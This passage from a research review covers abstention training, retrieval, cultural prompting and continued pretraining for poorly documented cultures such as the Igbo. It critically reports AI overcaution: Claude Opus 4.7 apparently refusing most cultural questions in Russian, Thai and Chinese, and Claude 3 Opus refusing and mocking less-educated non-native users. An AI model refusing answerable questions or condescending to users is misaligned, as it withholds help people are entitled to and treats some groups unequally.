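The number of "I don't know" answers in the training data therefore matters less than which questions they are paired with. This is useful for poorly documented cultures, because the training questions don't have to be about them. If the finding holds for larger models, a model trained to say "I don't know" to obscure questions about chemistry and medieval law should be more likely to say it about the kola nut too. But the developer has to repeat the familiarity check for each new model, since a question that one model can't answer may be easy for the next.

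The same effect can spoil preference training, because the reward model, a second model that scores the answers, also has to score answers on unfamiliar subjects. Kang and colleagues found that reward models, too, gave unfamiliar answers whatever score was typical of the unfamiliar examples they saw in training. If most of those examples were true answers, a reward model would tend to give the story of the five clans a high score. Scores that were too high did more harm than scores that were too low, so the researchers trained reward models to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. Language models trained with these reward models wrote more accurate biographies and plot summaries.

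### Penalising wrong answers

Most recent work uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. Kang and colleagues tried two reward schemes. Both gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, but "I don't know" got −3 in the first scheme and 0 in the second. On unfamiliar questions, models guessed more under the first scheme and abstained more under the second, where answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model has more than a 60 per cent chance of being right.

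*TruthRL* (2025) applies the idea with a method that compares several answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers the question about five lobes eight times, inventing an answer six times and saying "I don't know" twice. With a two-level reward, 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, all eight answers get −1. None is better than average, so the model learns nothing from the question. With a three-level reward, which gives abstentions 0, the average is −0.75. The abstentions are then 0.75 above the average and the inventions 0.25 below it, so training makes the model more likely to abstain. In the paper's experiments, the two-level reward soon drove abstention almost to zero, while the three-level reward kept a meaningful amount of it.

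Developers can adjust how cautious a model becomes. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (January 2026) reports that the size of the reward for abstaining controlled the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. It concludes that a moderate reward can substantially reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

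Users can also choose how confident the model must be before it answers. *TIAR* (2026) describes a method by Wu and colleagues in which the user sets a number *t* between 0 and 1, and abstaining earns 2*t* − 1 points. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, an answer with probability *p* of being correct earns 2*p* − 1 on average, so the model should answer only if *p* is greater than *t*. Someone looking for recipe ideas might set *t* at 0.5, and someone who has to speak at an Igbo funeral might set it at 0.9. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (October 2026) also trains a single model to follow an adjustable target, whereas an earlier method needed a separate model for every penalty. It reports that this training largely preserves the model's general abilities.

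These methods can go wrong early in training. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" that follows from the same arithmetic as the eight-answer example. When a group contains only errors and abstentions, the abstentions score higher. Suppose the model has stored a custom but recalls it in only one attempt in ten. In about 43 per cent of groups of eight, no answer will be correct, and training will push the model towards abstaining. Once all eight answers are "I don't know", they earn the same reward and learning stops, even if practice would have helped the model recall the custom.

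Researchers have proposed at least two ways to avoid this collapse. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which is about models that search for information, estimates how often the model succeeds on each question and gives a larger reward for abstaining where success is rare. It also reduces that reward when the model starts to abstain too much overall. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) argues that making abstention an action the model can take causes the collapse. Its remedy resembles an earlier method by Damani and colleagues, which rewards the model for correct answers and also for stating its confidence accurately. Software or the user can then discard the answers with low confidence.

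The second approach seems better for rare customs, because the model keeps trying to answer and so has more chances to recall something. But all of these methods need training questions with known answers. Developers can easily collect thousands about capitals and chemistry, while questions about Igbo ritual have to come from people who know it. Without such questions, developers are relying on the model's habit of abstaining to carry over from other subjects, and there is still little evidence that it does.

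### Comparing answers in several languages

A model can also check itself without further training. If it invents an answer, it may well invent a different one in another language, so disagreement is a reason to abstain. *MKA* (Duwal, 2025) tests a method in which software translates a multiple-choice question into six other languages, puts each version to the model, and translates the answers back. The software then selects the answer most similar to the rest, but abstains if agreement among the answers is below a threshold.

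Duwal tested five open models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on 200 exam questions per language. The best score rose by 71 per cent in Bengali, 21 per cent in Indonesian, 20 per cent in Swahili and 15.5 per cent in English. It fell by 25 per cent in Yoruba and 12 per cent in Japanese. Duwal suggests that poor translation explains the fall in Yoruba. If so, the method works worst for languages with little text, where errors are most common.

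The method seems to help in Bengali, but the gain is smaller than it looks. The best score without the method was 24.5 per cent, about what guessing among four options would give, and the score with it was 42 per cent. However, the two scores measure different things. The first is plain accuracy, while the second adds credit for declining questions that the model would have got wrong, then multiplies the result by the share of questions answered. On the second measure, a model with 24.5 per cent accuracy could score about 28 per cent by declining a quarter of the questions at random.

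Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *CausalAbstain*, had models criticise their own answers in several related languages. Some of this criticism was wrong, so for each question the method compares how far the criticism shifts the model's judgement of its answer with how far that judgement is from a coin toss when the model sees no criticism. If the shift is the larger of the two in at least one language, a majority vote across the languages decides whether to abstain. Otherwise, the method ignores the criticism. On exam questions in eight languages, GPT-4o made the right decision 73.8 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent using a simpler method that used all the criticism. The rate was 83 per cent in Italian but 66 per cent in Telugu, a language of southern India.

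Both studies used translated tests. On cultural questions, agreement between languages may be a poor sign that an answer is true. A model that has learned only that ceremonial objects symbolise unity could give that answer about the kola nut in all six languages and pass a test of agreement. Such a test could also reject good answers. In Veselovsky and colleagues' example, GPT-4o described pumpkins as orange by default even though it had learned that Japanese pumpkins are green. If it gave the local answer in one language and the usual answer in five others, a majority vote would select orange. For a custom that the model has learned only in the community's own language, giving that language more weight would probably be better than counting all languages equally.

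### How a model can end up refusing a whole community

Training a model to abstain more often usually produces some false abstentions too. Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, found this in models adapted to French and Greek. They translated 313 solvable maths problems into both languages, along with 1,102 versions made unsolvable by removing or contradicting necessary information. They gave these to Llama 3.1 8B and two models based on it, French-Alpaca and the Greek Krikri. They used two forms of instructions, one of which explicitly allowed the model to call a problem unsolvable.

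When allowed to abstain, the original model abstained most in English, French-Alpaca in French and Krikri in Greek. Each adapted model correctly rejected more unsolvable problems in its new language, but also rejected more solvable ones. The adapted models seem to have become more likely to abstain without getting better at recognizing when they should. A classifier that used Krikri's internal activity to separate solvable from unsolvable problems was less accurate in Greek than in English.

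Some of these rejections may have been sensible. Krikri solved only about 15 per cent of the solvable problems in Greek when simply told to solve them, so it often declined problems it would have got wrong anyway. Missing information in a maths problem is also very different from missing knowledge of a custom. Still, the study shows that developers can't assume a model abstains more in a language because its judgement is better.

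The risk of refusing answerable questions is greatest when a model can answer some questions about a people correctly but can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose it would answer 20 out of 100 questions about Igbo customs correctly, and 90 out of 100 about American ones. Training gives it 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Answering every Igbo question would earn 20 − 80 = −60 points, and answering every American one would earn 90 − 10 = 80. The model therefore scores best by answering all the American questions and refusing all the Igbo ones, including the 20 it would have got right. If it could distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, it would refuse only 80 of the Igbo questions.

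Nothing in this reward is specific to the Igbo, and the developer may not notice the result. If questions about the Igbo made up 1 per cent of a test, refusing them all would lower the model's overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points and would remove many errors. A penalty that applies when the model abstains too much overall, like the one in *To Answer or to Abstain*, could easily fail to prevent these refusals. The model may even learn to use the name of a people, or the language of the question, as a shortcut for deciding when to decline.

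Something like this may have happened with Claude Opus 4.7. On the cultural questions in *MSQA*, it scored between 61 and 69 in French, Portuguese, Korean, Spanish and Indonesian, but only 30.8 in Russian, 16.9 in Thai and 11.3 in Chinese. If it had answered every question in those three languages, it would have given about 276 wrong answers in them, but it gave only about 231 in all 11 languages together. The published totals fit best if it declined most of the questions in Russian, Thai and Chinese.

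Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 59.0, 51.0 and 43.9 in the same three languages, so the newer model had probably learned many of the answers it withheld. The cause is unclear, but it is very unlikely to be a lack of text, at least in Chinese, which is one of the best-documented languages on the web. A developer looking only at the overall figures would have seen that the newer model gave fewer wrong answers than any other in the test.

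Models can also answer the same question less accurately for some users than for others. In a study reported by MIT News, Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues put short descriptions of the user before science and general-knowledge questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 were all less accurate when the description said the user had little formal education or was not a native English speaker. The drop was largest for users with both traits. Claude 3 Opus also did significantly worse for users from Iran than for equally educated users from the United States.

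Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11 per cent of questions from users described as less educated, non-native speakers, compared with 3.6 per cent when the user was not described. It withheld answers about subjects such as anatomy, nuclear power and history from less educated Iranians and Russians. These were false abstentions, because it answered the same questions correctly for other users. When the researchers read the refusals to less educated users, they found condescending or mocking language in 43.7 per cent of them.

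All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and few people begin a question with a description of their schooling. But newer chatbots often remember details from past conversations, and a user's English can reveal that they are not a native speaker. The test would be worth repeating on the 2026 models, which have had much more training in when to decline.

When a model is usually wrong about a community, refusing all questions about it is arguably better for now than misinforming people. If four out of five answers about Igbo customs are wrong, a person with an Igbo grandmother is better off asking her, particularly when a mistake would cause offence at a funeral. But refusing every question also withholds the one answer in five that would be correct, and people with nobody to ask get nothing. Developers should therefore report correct and false abstentions separately for each language and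 community, and treat a near-total refusal as a gap they still have to fill.

### What a useful admission contains

*AA-Omniscience* grades a bare "I don't know" the same as a more helpful admission of ignorance. One of its examples of a "not attempted" answer is "I'm not certain of the exact value without checking a reliable source or table". This is more helpful than "I don't know" because it tells the reader which part is uncertain and what kind of source would settle it, though naming the table would be better.

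A good admission of ignorance about the kola nut would begin with what the model does know. The model could say that an Igbo host presents kola nuts to guests, that the eldest man usually blesses them, and that the number of lobes has a meaning. It could then say that it doesn't know what five lobes mean and that the meaning may vary by area, and suggest asking the host or an elder from the same town, which a guest could do within a minute. A refusal such as "I'm not able to help with questions about Igbo culture" would leave the guest worse informed and perhaps insulted.

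The right source depends on the subject. For a word in Tamil, it might be a dictionary or a teacher, and for the water channels of Bengaluru, it would be the Neeruganti elders. If a community keeps a ceremony to itself, the model should send the user to the people with the authority to speak about it, without hinting at what they might say. "Consult a cultural expert" is too vague to help, and it may send people to an outside scholar when a neighbour would know better.

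Any person or institution the model suggests consulting must exist. Jung and Gonen found that a model can invent things even while declining to answer, and a model that invents rituals could presumably invent a museum or a professor. Describing the kind of person to consult is safer than naming one, unless the model has just looked up the name.

Current training does little to encourage admissions of this kind, because it rewards a curt refusal as much as a careful one. Developers could give some credit for true background information and for a usable suggestion, and subtract points for anything invented. They would have to keep the credit smaller than the reward for a correct answer, or the model would learn to recite background on questions it could have answered. Someone from the community would also have to check the background, since a model that is wrong about the five lobes may also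 be wrong about who says the blessing.

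## Supplying context when the model answers

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still add context to its prompt. Naming the culture takes almost no effort, and may be enough if the model has learned a local custom but gives a dominant culture's custom instead. Finding or writing documents about the local custom takes more work, but it can also help a model that never learned the custom.

### Naming the culture

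The example of GPT-4o's orange pumpkin comes from a larger study in which Veselovsky and colleagues measured how much naming the country helps models give local answers. Each question offered an American answer and a local one, such as George or Sergey as the more likely name "here". Seven models from 2024 answered the questions in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, with no other clue to the country. They also answered in English after a sentence such as "I live in Turkey".

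Naming the country usually raised the share of local answers by more than 10 percentage points. For Aya 8B, a multilingual model, the increase in Bengali was 68 points. When the language was the only clue, Gemma 2 9B chose the local answer 58 per cent of the time on average, little better than guessing. It did so 89 per cent of the time when the country was named, so it had learned many local facts that it did not use when given only the language.

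Even one local word before the question, such as the name of a dish or a currency, closed much of the gap. A question about what five lobes mean to the Igbo already contains such clues, so naming the culture again can add little. That may be why role prompts barely changed the models' accuracy in Uzor and colleagues' Igbo test.

Naming the country can also make answers more alike. Veselovsky and colleagues had models write 30 stories from each of 24 prompts and scored how similar the stories were in meaning. When the prompt named a country, the average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B. For GPT-4o it rose only from 0.317 to 0.324, an increase that could be due to chance. An AI judge also rated the stories as more stereotyped when the prompt named the country, but nobody from those countries read the stories to check the ratings.

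*Steering* aims to bring out local knowledge without this sameness. A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded it for prompts with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction that represents the effect of the sentence. They then left the sentence out and added a multiple of the direction, α, while Gemma 2 9B wrote its answer:

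new activity = old activity + α × direction

Steering raised the average share of local answers from 58 to 72 per cent, a little under half the gain from naming the country. Stories written with steering were almost as varied as those written with no country named, and the AI judge rated them less stereotyped than those written with the country named. A steering direction calculated only from questions about personal names also improved answers about cities and customs, so it seems to act as a general signal to give local answers.

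Steering requires access to the model's internals, so users of a closed chatbot cannot do it themselves. This study tried it on only one small model. Like naming the country, steering cannot supply knowledge the model lacks.

### Prompting for a country's values

Developers can name a country in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. Researchers call this *cultural prompting*. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) tested it with a 24-question survey about work and life. The answers give a country six scores, for traits such as individualism and tolerance of uncertainty. The paper compared a model with a country by adding up the differences between their six scores.

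Seven of the eight models moved closer to the six countries overall when the prompt named the country. DeepSeek-V3.1's total distance fell from 1,037 points to 792, but Llama 3.1's rose by 27 per cent. Across all the models, the distance fell by 22 per cent for India and 17 per cent for China, hardly changed for Iran, and rose by 14 per cent for France.

When told to answer for France, all eight models gave answers closer to the United States than to France, by an average of 72 points. France is one of the best-documented countries, so a lack of text probably doesn't explain this. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 changed their answers most from country to country, yet neither was among the three most accurate models. Luther and Brown suspect that the two models changed their answers too much, which would fit the finding that naming a country can produce stereotypes.

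In a separate study of six models, *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) compared naming China with asking in Chinese. When the questions were in English and named no country, the models' scores differed from China's by an average of 37 points per trait. Asking in Chinese reduced this to 32, and naming China in English reduced it to 26. Doing both gave 29, so naming China was less effective in Chinese than in English. GPT-5 and the two DeepSeek models never got within 20 points per trait of China's scores under any prompt.

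The survey limits both studies because one or two questions account for most of the variation in each trait. As with the moral surveys, a model that matches a national average may still give an individual bad advice. The studies still show that developers should test a cultural prompt for each model and country before relying on it.

### Listing the relevant customs first

People often need to know about customs they have not asked about. Someone who asks for sunscreen advice before a trip may also need to know what clothing is acceptable there. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a helper model to write out the social norms that apply to a situation. A second model, which they left unchanged, receives these norms before it answers.

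The helper, a version of Qwen3.5 9B, learned from 1,290 examples based on 610 norms from 124 countries and regions. Many of the norms appear in three kinds of scenario: one in which someone has yet to act, one in which they follow the norm and one in which they break it. This teaches the helper to infer the norm instead of assuming that whatever people do in the scenario is customary.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 483 questions that involve local norms. The share of Qwen3.5 4B's answers that mentioned at least one norm from the answer key was 52 per cent without the helper and 77 per cent with it. The share rose for all 14 models they tried, by 13.5 to 36.4 percentage points.

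Most of this gain came without training the helper. The share was 75 per cent when an untrained copy of Qwen3.5 4B wrote out the norms for itself in a separate step, and 58 per cent when the model reasoned in general terms before answering. The model received no new information in either case, so it must already have been able to state many of the norms it left out. Human judges who read answers to 50 of the questions rated an untrained helper with three worked examples about as highly as the trained one.

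This suggests an easy way to get a model to use what it knows, which is to have it list the relevant local customs before it answers. But this could make confabulation worse. Even with the trained helper, only about half of the norms in the answers matched the answer key on average. The rest may include both real customs that the key leaves out and errors. A helper that has never learned what five lobes mean could write down the story of the five clans, and the second model would probably repeat it.

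### Searching the web and curated databases

Retrieval can supply facts the model never learned, if someone has published them. In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) compared Google searches with a database that combined four existing collections of cultural information. Three models used the database, but only Gemini 1.5 Flash could also use Google search.

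Gemini did best with search on two factual tests, one about everyday life in ten countries and one about acceptable behaviour. On the everyday questions about Ethiopia, search raised its accuracy from 60 to 74 per cent, while the database raised it only to 63 per cent. When asked without help for the country's most popular sports team, Gemini chose Real Madrid over the correct option, "coffee", which refers to the club Ethiopian Coffee.

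The database was less useful partly because it lacked many necessary facts. In two of its four collections, 19 and 25 per cent of the entries were about the United States. The software also often found passages about the right country but the wrong situation. When Zhang and colleagues retrieved the three most similar norms from their training data and gave them to Qwen3.5 4B, its answers mentioned the correct norms slightly less often than with no help.

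Search also made Gemini more likely to repeat stereotypes, perhaps because web pages that repeat a stereotype can look like evidence for it. In one test, a question said that someone was "a fighter" and asked which of four nationalities the person had. The only correct answer was that one couldn't tell. Gemini usually gave that answer without search, but with search it chose the stereotyped nationality considerably more often.

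Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues had nine people from each of the ten countries rate stories that Gemini set in their country. The raters saw no significant difference in cultural awareness between stories written with search, with the database or with neither. The comparison put search at a slight disadvantage, because Gemini sometimes summarised a topic from the search results instead of telling a story, and the raters marked this down. Even so, a model needs more than facts such as the name of a football club to write convincingly about life in Ethiopia.

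### Who benefits from search

Search helps most where the web already has a lot to offer. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, measured how many different claims 27 models made about 155 topics, with and without passages from Google results. They sorted the claims into groups with the same meaning and calculated

diversity = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

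where *p* is the share of claims in each group. If a model made 100 different claims equally often, its score would be 100. If it made one of them most of the time, the score would be much lower.

Retrieval raised the average variety score from about 1,055 to about 1,794, though the score doesn't measure accuracy. The gain was larger for topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China than for those about the other countries. Countries whose search results contained more varied claims tended to gain more (a correlation of 0.73). Wright and colleagues ran all the searches from the United States, which may have hidden some local pages. Every country-specific topic already had a reasonably good article in English Wikipedia, so peoples with only a few pages online would probably gain less.

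Newer chatbots still have trouble finding local sources. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories published the same day in six languages. Average accuracy was 89 to 91 per cent in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish, but only 79 per cent in Hindi. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.

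The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, so poor command of the language does not explain their lower scores on Hindi questions. On those questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi-language news outlet. For example, one BBC Hindi story said that Indians make up 7 per cent of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbots answered from English pages that gave 10 to 12 per cent. BBC Hindi covers more local stories, which explains part of the gap, but Hindi scores were still lower when Suzgun and colleagues compared questions on the same topic.

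More than 70 per cent of the errors in all six languages happened because the chatbot found nothing relevant or found a source with different details. When it found the right source, it nearly always gave the right answer. Better search in local languages might therefore help more than a better model. The BBC is unusually easy to find online, so customs that only a village newsletter describes are likely to be harder to find. Chen and colleagues similarly found in *MSQA* that general web search did not reliably fill the gaps on cultural questions.

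Search does not always stop a model from accepting false information in a question, either. When Suzgun and colleagues slightly altered the facts in their questions, accuracy fell to between 19 and 70 per cent, and the most easily misled chatbot accepted the false detail 64 per cent of the time. An altered detail may be harder to catch than a phantom item such as an invented ritual, where the lack of search results is a warning sign. For example, a search about why the youngest guest must take the fifth lobe of a kola nut finds real pages about kola nuts, which can make the false detail seem plausible.

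### Collections written by the community

A community can also write the documents itself. For *Mod-Guide*, Das, Sultana and colleagues (2026) worked with two minorities in Bangladesh: Hindus and the Chakma, a mostly Buddhist Indigenous people. Over a month, 22 members shared 132 examples of social media posts and other remarks they found insensitive. They explained why, drawing on scripture, oral history and their own experience. When someone submits a post for feedback, software finds related passages in this collection and gives them to GPT-4, which assesses the post.

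Many Chakma live in the Chittagong Hill Tracts, which have a long history of military occupation and displacement. One of the posts told people who wanted the army to leave the hills that they didn't know much. Without the collection, GPT-4 judged the post neither hurtful nor insensitive. With it, GPT-4 called the post dismissive, which an expert from an Indigenous community found more accurate. The collection also improved an answer about whether Hindus should worship idols, on which Hindu traditions differ. The new answer explained what idols mean to "some Hindus" instead of giving general advice about respect.

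The evidence that this works is thin. Only two experts checked the answers, and they looked at ten posts. The test posts came from the collection, so the software could retrieve an explanation of the exact post GPT-4 was assessing. A new post might have no close match. Even with the collection, GPT-4 missed a vulgar insult aimed at Indigenous women. A further study with 15 people compared feedback styles, such as a teacher's or a judge's, but did not test whether retrieval made the feedback more useful.

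A collection of this kind still has practical advantages over training. The community can correct or remove a passage without retraining the model, and a reader can see which passage an answer used. The collection can also include passages that disagree. But Das and colleagues used OpenAI's model, so the retrieved passages went to an outside company. A community that wants to control its material would need to run a model on its own computers, and even then should probably leave out anything sacred.

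### A language in the prompt

If a model has learned almost nothing of a language, a developer can put a dictionary or grammar book in the prompt. Tanzer and colleagues tested this in 2024 with Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia that, according to *Cartridges* (2025), has virtually no web presence. In their test, Machine Translation from One Book, a model translates new sentences using a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences. Even the shortened version of the book used in *SIEVE* (2026) takes up about 50,000 tokens, and *SIEVE* also uses about 375 pairs of sentences.

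Tanzer and colleagues' results suggested that a model could learn to translate from a grammar book. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) asked which part of the book was responsible for those results. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the book's translated examples and its grammar explanations separately. The scores below measure how closely the translations matched the correct ones in letters and words, with 100 for a perfect match.

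| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The examples made up less than a fifth of the book, but the model translated into English about as well with them alone as with the whole book. It translated into Kalamang slightly better with the whole book. Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, because translation scores rose with the number of words from the test sentences that appeared in the prompt. In Guarani, a South American language that Gemini already knew to some extent, adding a whole grammar book lowered the score from 26.6 to 22.2.

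The explanations were of some use. When the task was to tell a correct Kalamang sentence from a scrambled one, Gemini did best with the translated examples plus a long, standardised list of the grammatical features of Kalamang and English, such as word order. Spencer and Kongborrirak (2024), in *Can LLMs Help Create Grammar?*, also report that GPT-4o mini translated better into Moklen, an endangered language of southern Thailand, when given formal grammar rules written by a person. They tested only about 40 sentences and relied on automatic scores, so this is weak evidence against Aycock and colleagues' result.

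All of these results come from 2024 models. Newer models can reason at length before answering and may be better at applying written rules. Two papers explore this possibility. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) examines whether artificial examples of grammatical reasoning improve translation, and *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) uses rewards to train models to learn a language from the prompt. A higher score on the Kalamang test would not by itself show that a model had learned from the rules, so researchers would need to repeat the comparison between explanations and examples.

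For now, someone with a limited budget for an undocumented language should probably spend it on translated sentences before grammatical description. The sentences need careful preparation. In Moklen, for example, *maklaw* means "to speak", but software that splits it into *ma* and *klaw* turns it into "horse" and "speak". Translated sentences and grammatical descriptions can reduce invented words and garbled grammar, but they contain little about a people's customs except where the example sentences mention them.

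### When there is nothing to retrieve

Fewer than 1,000 people speak Moklen, and most of them are over 50. The language is mainly spoken and has little or no presence online. Linguists began to document it thoroughly in late 2017 and have produced a trial dictionary, from which Spencer and Kongborrirak took about 1,000 basic words. The dictionary might give a model the Moklen word for "father", but not what a Moklen father is expected to do at his daughter's wedding.

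A search for that information could make the answer worse. It might return pages about Thai or Malay weddings, and the model could then present a neighbouring people's custom as the answer, with a citation that makes the mistake more convincing. The same mistake could happen with the Neeruganti, since a search about managing lakes would find plenty of engineering manuals. A developer can reduce this risk by instructing the model to check that a document is about the people in the question, and to tell the user if it finds no such document.

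To fill the gap, someone has to record what people know, with their agreement. The small Bangladeshi collection took a month, and Das and colleagues already had relationships with both communities from earlier research. Recording takes far more work than adding a country's name to a prompt, but it is the only remedy discussed here that can provide knowledge nobody had written down.

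## Adding missing texts through training

Once someone has recorded new text, a developer can store it for retrieval or train a model on it. Retrieved text helps with one answer at a time, and only if the software finds the right page. Continued pretraining is meant to make the knowledge part of the model, so that a story set in an Igbo house could include the blessing of the kola nut without anyone asking for it. Training costs far more than retrieval, and its effects are much harder to undo.

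### From new text to a retrained model

The developer first gathers relevant text and removes duplicates, garbled pages and text in the wrong language. The developer then mixes in the kinds of text the model originally learned from, such as English web pages and computer code. Without these, the model tends to lose old abilities as it learns the new material, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. The model then trains on the mixture as it did in pretraining, and usually needs fine-tuning afterwards. Finally, the developer retests it on questions kept out of the training data.

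The mix of texts used in further training matters a good deal. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AfriqueLLM*, trained several open models further on about 26 billion tokens, mostly in 20 African languages. When they trained Gemma 3 12B on ordinary text alone, it translated much better, but its score on exam questions in African languages fell by 1.5 percentage points. They then added about a billion tokens of code, a billion of mathematics and 324 million of text that GPT-4.1 had translated from English. With this mix, the exam score recovered, and the maths score ended almost 7 points higher than before the further training.

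Some forgetting occurred even though the mixture included more than 4 billion tokens of English, French, Portuguese and Arabic. Average scores in English and French fell by about 10 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, but by less than 2 per cent for Qwen 3 8B. Developers therefore have to test a model's old abilities as well as its new ones.

For a poorly documented culture, the retest should ask about facts from the added text in different words, ask about customs the text leaves out, and include phantom items. A model that has learned to write fluently about Igbo life may confabulate more convincingly about what it hasn't learned.

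### NileChat

In *NileChat*, El Mekki, Atou and colleagues (2025) set out to teach a small model the language, customs and values of two communities. They adapted Qwen 2.5 3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to the Arabic spoken in Egypt and Morocco. Both dialects have many speakers but relatively little text, partly because most formal writing is in Modern Standard Arabic.

Much of the new text came from Command R+, an open model with 104 billion parameters that could already write the Egyptian and Moroccan dialects reasonably well. It translated 5.5 million English educational texts into each dialect. These translations cover many subjects, but the researchers warn that translated text tends to keep the cultural perspective of its source. On an automatic measure of how dialectal a text is, from 0 to 1, the translations scored only 0.45 for Egyptian and 0.32 for Moroccan, probably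 because many scientific terms have no dialect equivalent.

To add local content, the researchers had Command R+ write stories, personal essays, blog posts, reviews and conversations. Each prompt combined several ingredients:

- a local news report or a Wikipedia article about something such as a dish or a festival
- proverbs, everyday expressions or lines from television programmes, with English translations
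- a description of an imaginary person, based on an Egyptian's or Moroccan's answers to the World Values Survey

This produced about 1.5 million Egyptian and 750,000 Moroccan texts, which the software rated much more dialectal, at 0.84 and 0.72.

The third source was the web. The researchers searched for 11,000 cultural concepts, including foods, clothes, handicrafts and music, and took text from the top 20 results for each, leaving out social media. This gave them about 140,000 articles. A filter for repeated phrases removed about 4 per cent of the synthetic text. The final mixture also contained existing dialect text, Modern Standard Arabic, English, French, mathematics and code, and totalled 98.6 billion words. Generating the synthetic text took 1,096 hours on four graphics processors, and training on the final mixture took 750 hours on the same number.

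After fine-tuning, NileChat was much better at both dialects than Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, the standard chat version of the model it came from. Reading comprehension accuracy rose from 51 to 73 per cent in Egyptian and from 41 to 70 per cent in Moroccan, and the average translation score rose from 13.2 to 21.3 out of 100.

Cultural knowledge improved too. Another model, Gemma 3 27B, compared NileChat's answers to questions about each country with the correct answers and graded them from 0 to 10. The average rose from 2.9 to 5.7 for Egypt and from 2.3 to 5.9 for Morocco. Better command of the dialect doesn't fully explain the improvement. Atlas-Chat 9B, a model three times as large that other researchers had tuned for Moroccan Arabic, did slightly better than NileChat at Moroccan reading comprehension but scored only 4.8 on Moroccan culture.

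Even so, the result is less impressive beside Gemma 3 4B, a general model of similar size. Without any of this training, Gemma scored 7.6 on Egyptian culture and 5.4 on Moroccan, although it got only about a third of the reading questions right. The judge is from the same model family and may favour Gemma's answers, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference in the Egyptian scores. These comparisons are also between finished models, so they cannot show whether the translated, generated or retrieved text contributed most to NileChat's knowledge.

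The evidence on values is the weakest. El Mekki and colleagues turned World Values Survey questions into a multiple-choice test and scored each answer by the share of Egyptians or Moroccans who had chosen it. NileChat improved on most of the 13 themes, such as economic values and attitudes to migration, but not on religious values in Morocco or on political interest and participation in Egypt. However, the imaginary people in its training data came from the same survey, so the test is not independent of the training data. The scoring also favours the majority answer. If 60 per cent of Moroccans give one answer and 40 per cent another, a model scores best by always giving the first, and users would not learn from its answers that Moroccans disagree.

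NileChat's reading and translation scores rose sharply during the first 10 billion tokens of training and levelled off after about 60 billion. These scores measure language ability, so they don't show that 10 billion tokens are enough to learn a culture.

### Fluency improves more than knowledge

*AfriqueLLM* also found its clearest gains in language. Gemma 3 12B's translation score rose by 21 points, while its exam score rose by less than one. Qwen 3 14B improved on both, but it had started out weak in African languages. Much of its exam gain probably came from being able to use what it had already learned in English to answer questions in Hausa or Zulu.

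After the training, Qwen's average score on Igbo tests nearly doubled, from 32.9 to 61.0. But the trained model, AfriqueQwen 14B, still did badly on the open-ended questions in Uzor and colleagues' Igbo test.

The gains were also almost entirely limited to the languages included in training. Yu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 4B, on the original 20 languages and tested it on five others, including Ewe, Twi and Wolof. Its average score on those five was 32.3 before training and 32.0 after. When they added text in 30 more languages, including those five, the score rose to 48.6, with no overall loss in the original 20.

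Slovene is far better supplied, with about 40 billion tokens of authentic text. In *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language*, Vreš, Arčon and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B further to make GaMS3. The first stage put English and Slovene versions of the same texts side by side. The second stage, by far the largest, used general text in Slovene, English and three languages closely related to Slovene. The third used long, high-quality documents.

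Besides web pages, the project used old newspapers, journals and books from the Slovene national library, mostly supplied as scanned images. One model transcribed the pages, another discarded empty ones and joined the rest, and software removed errors such as a paragraph that the transcriber had repeated a hundred times. The library material came to 12.8 billion tokens, about an eighth of the second stage. The same method could work for other languages with printed archives, though it can't recover what was never printed.

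GaMS3 translated into Slovene better than Gemma 3 12B and answered in the wrong language in 1 per cent of cases, compared with 16 per cent for Gemma. In blind comparisons by Slovene users, it won 61 per cent of the votes that weren't ties, compared with 43 per cent for Gemma. The model may well have learned a good deal about Slovene life from the old newspapers, but the knowledge tests would hardly show it, because they were mostly machine translations of English tests.

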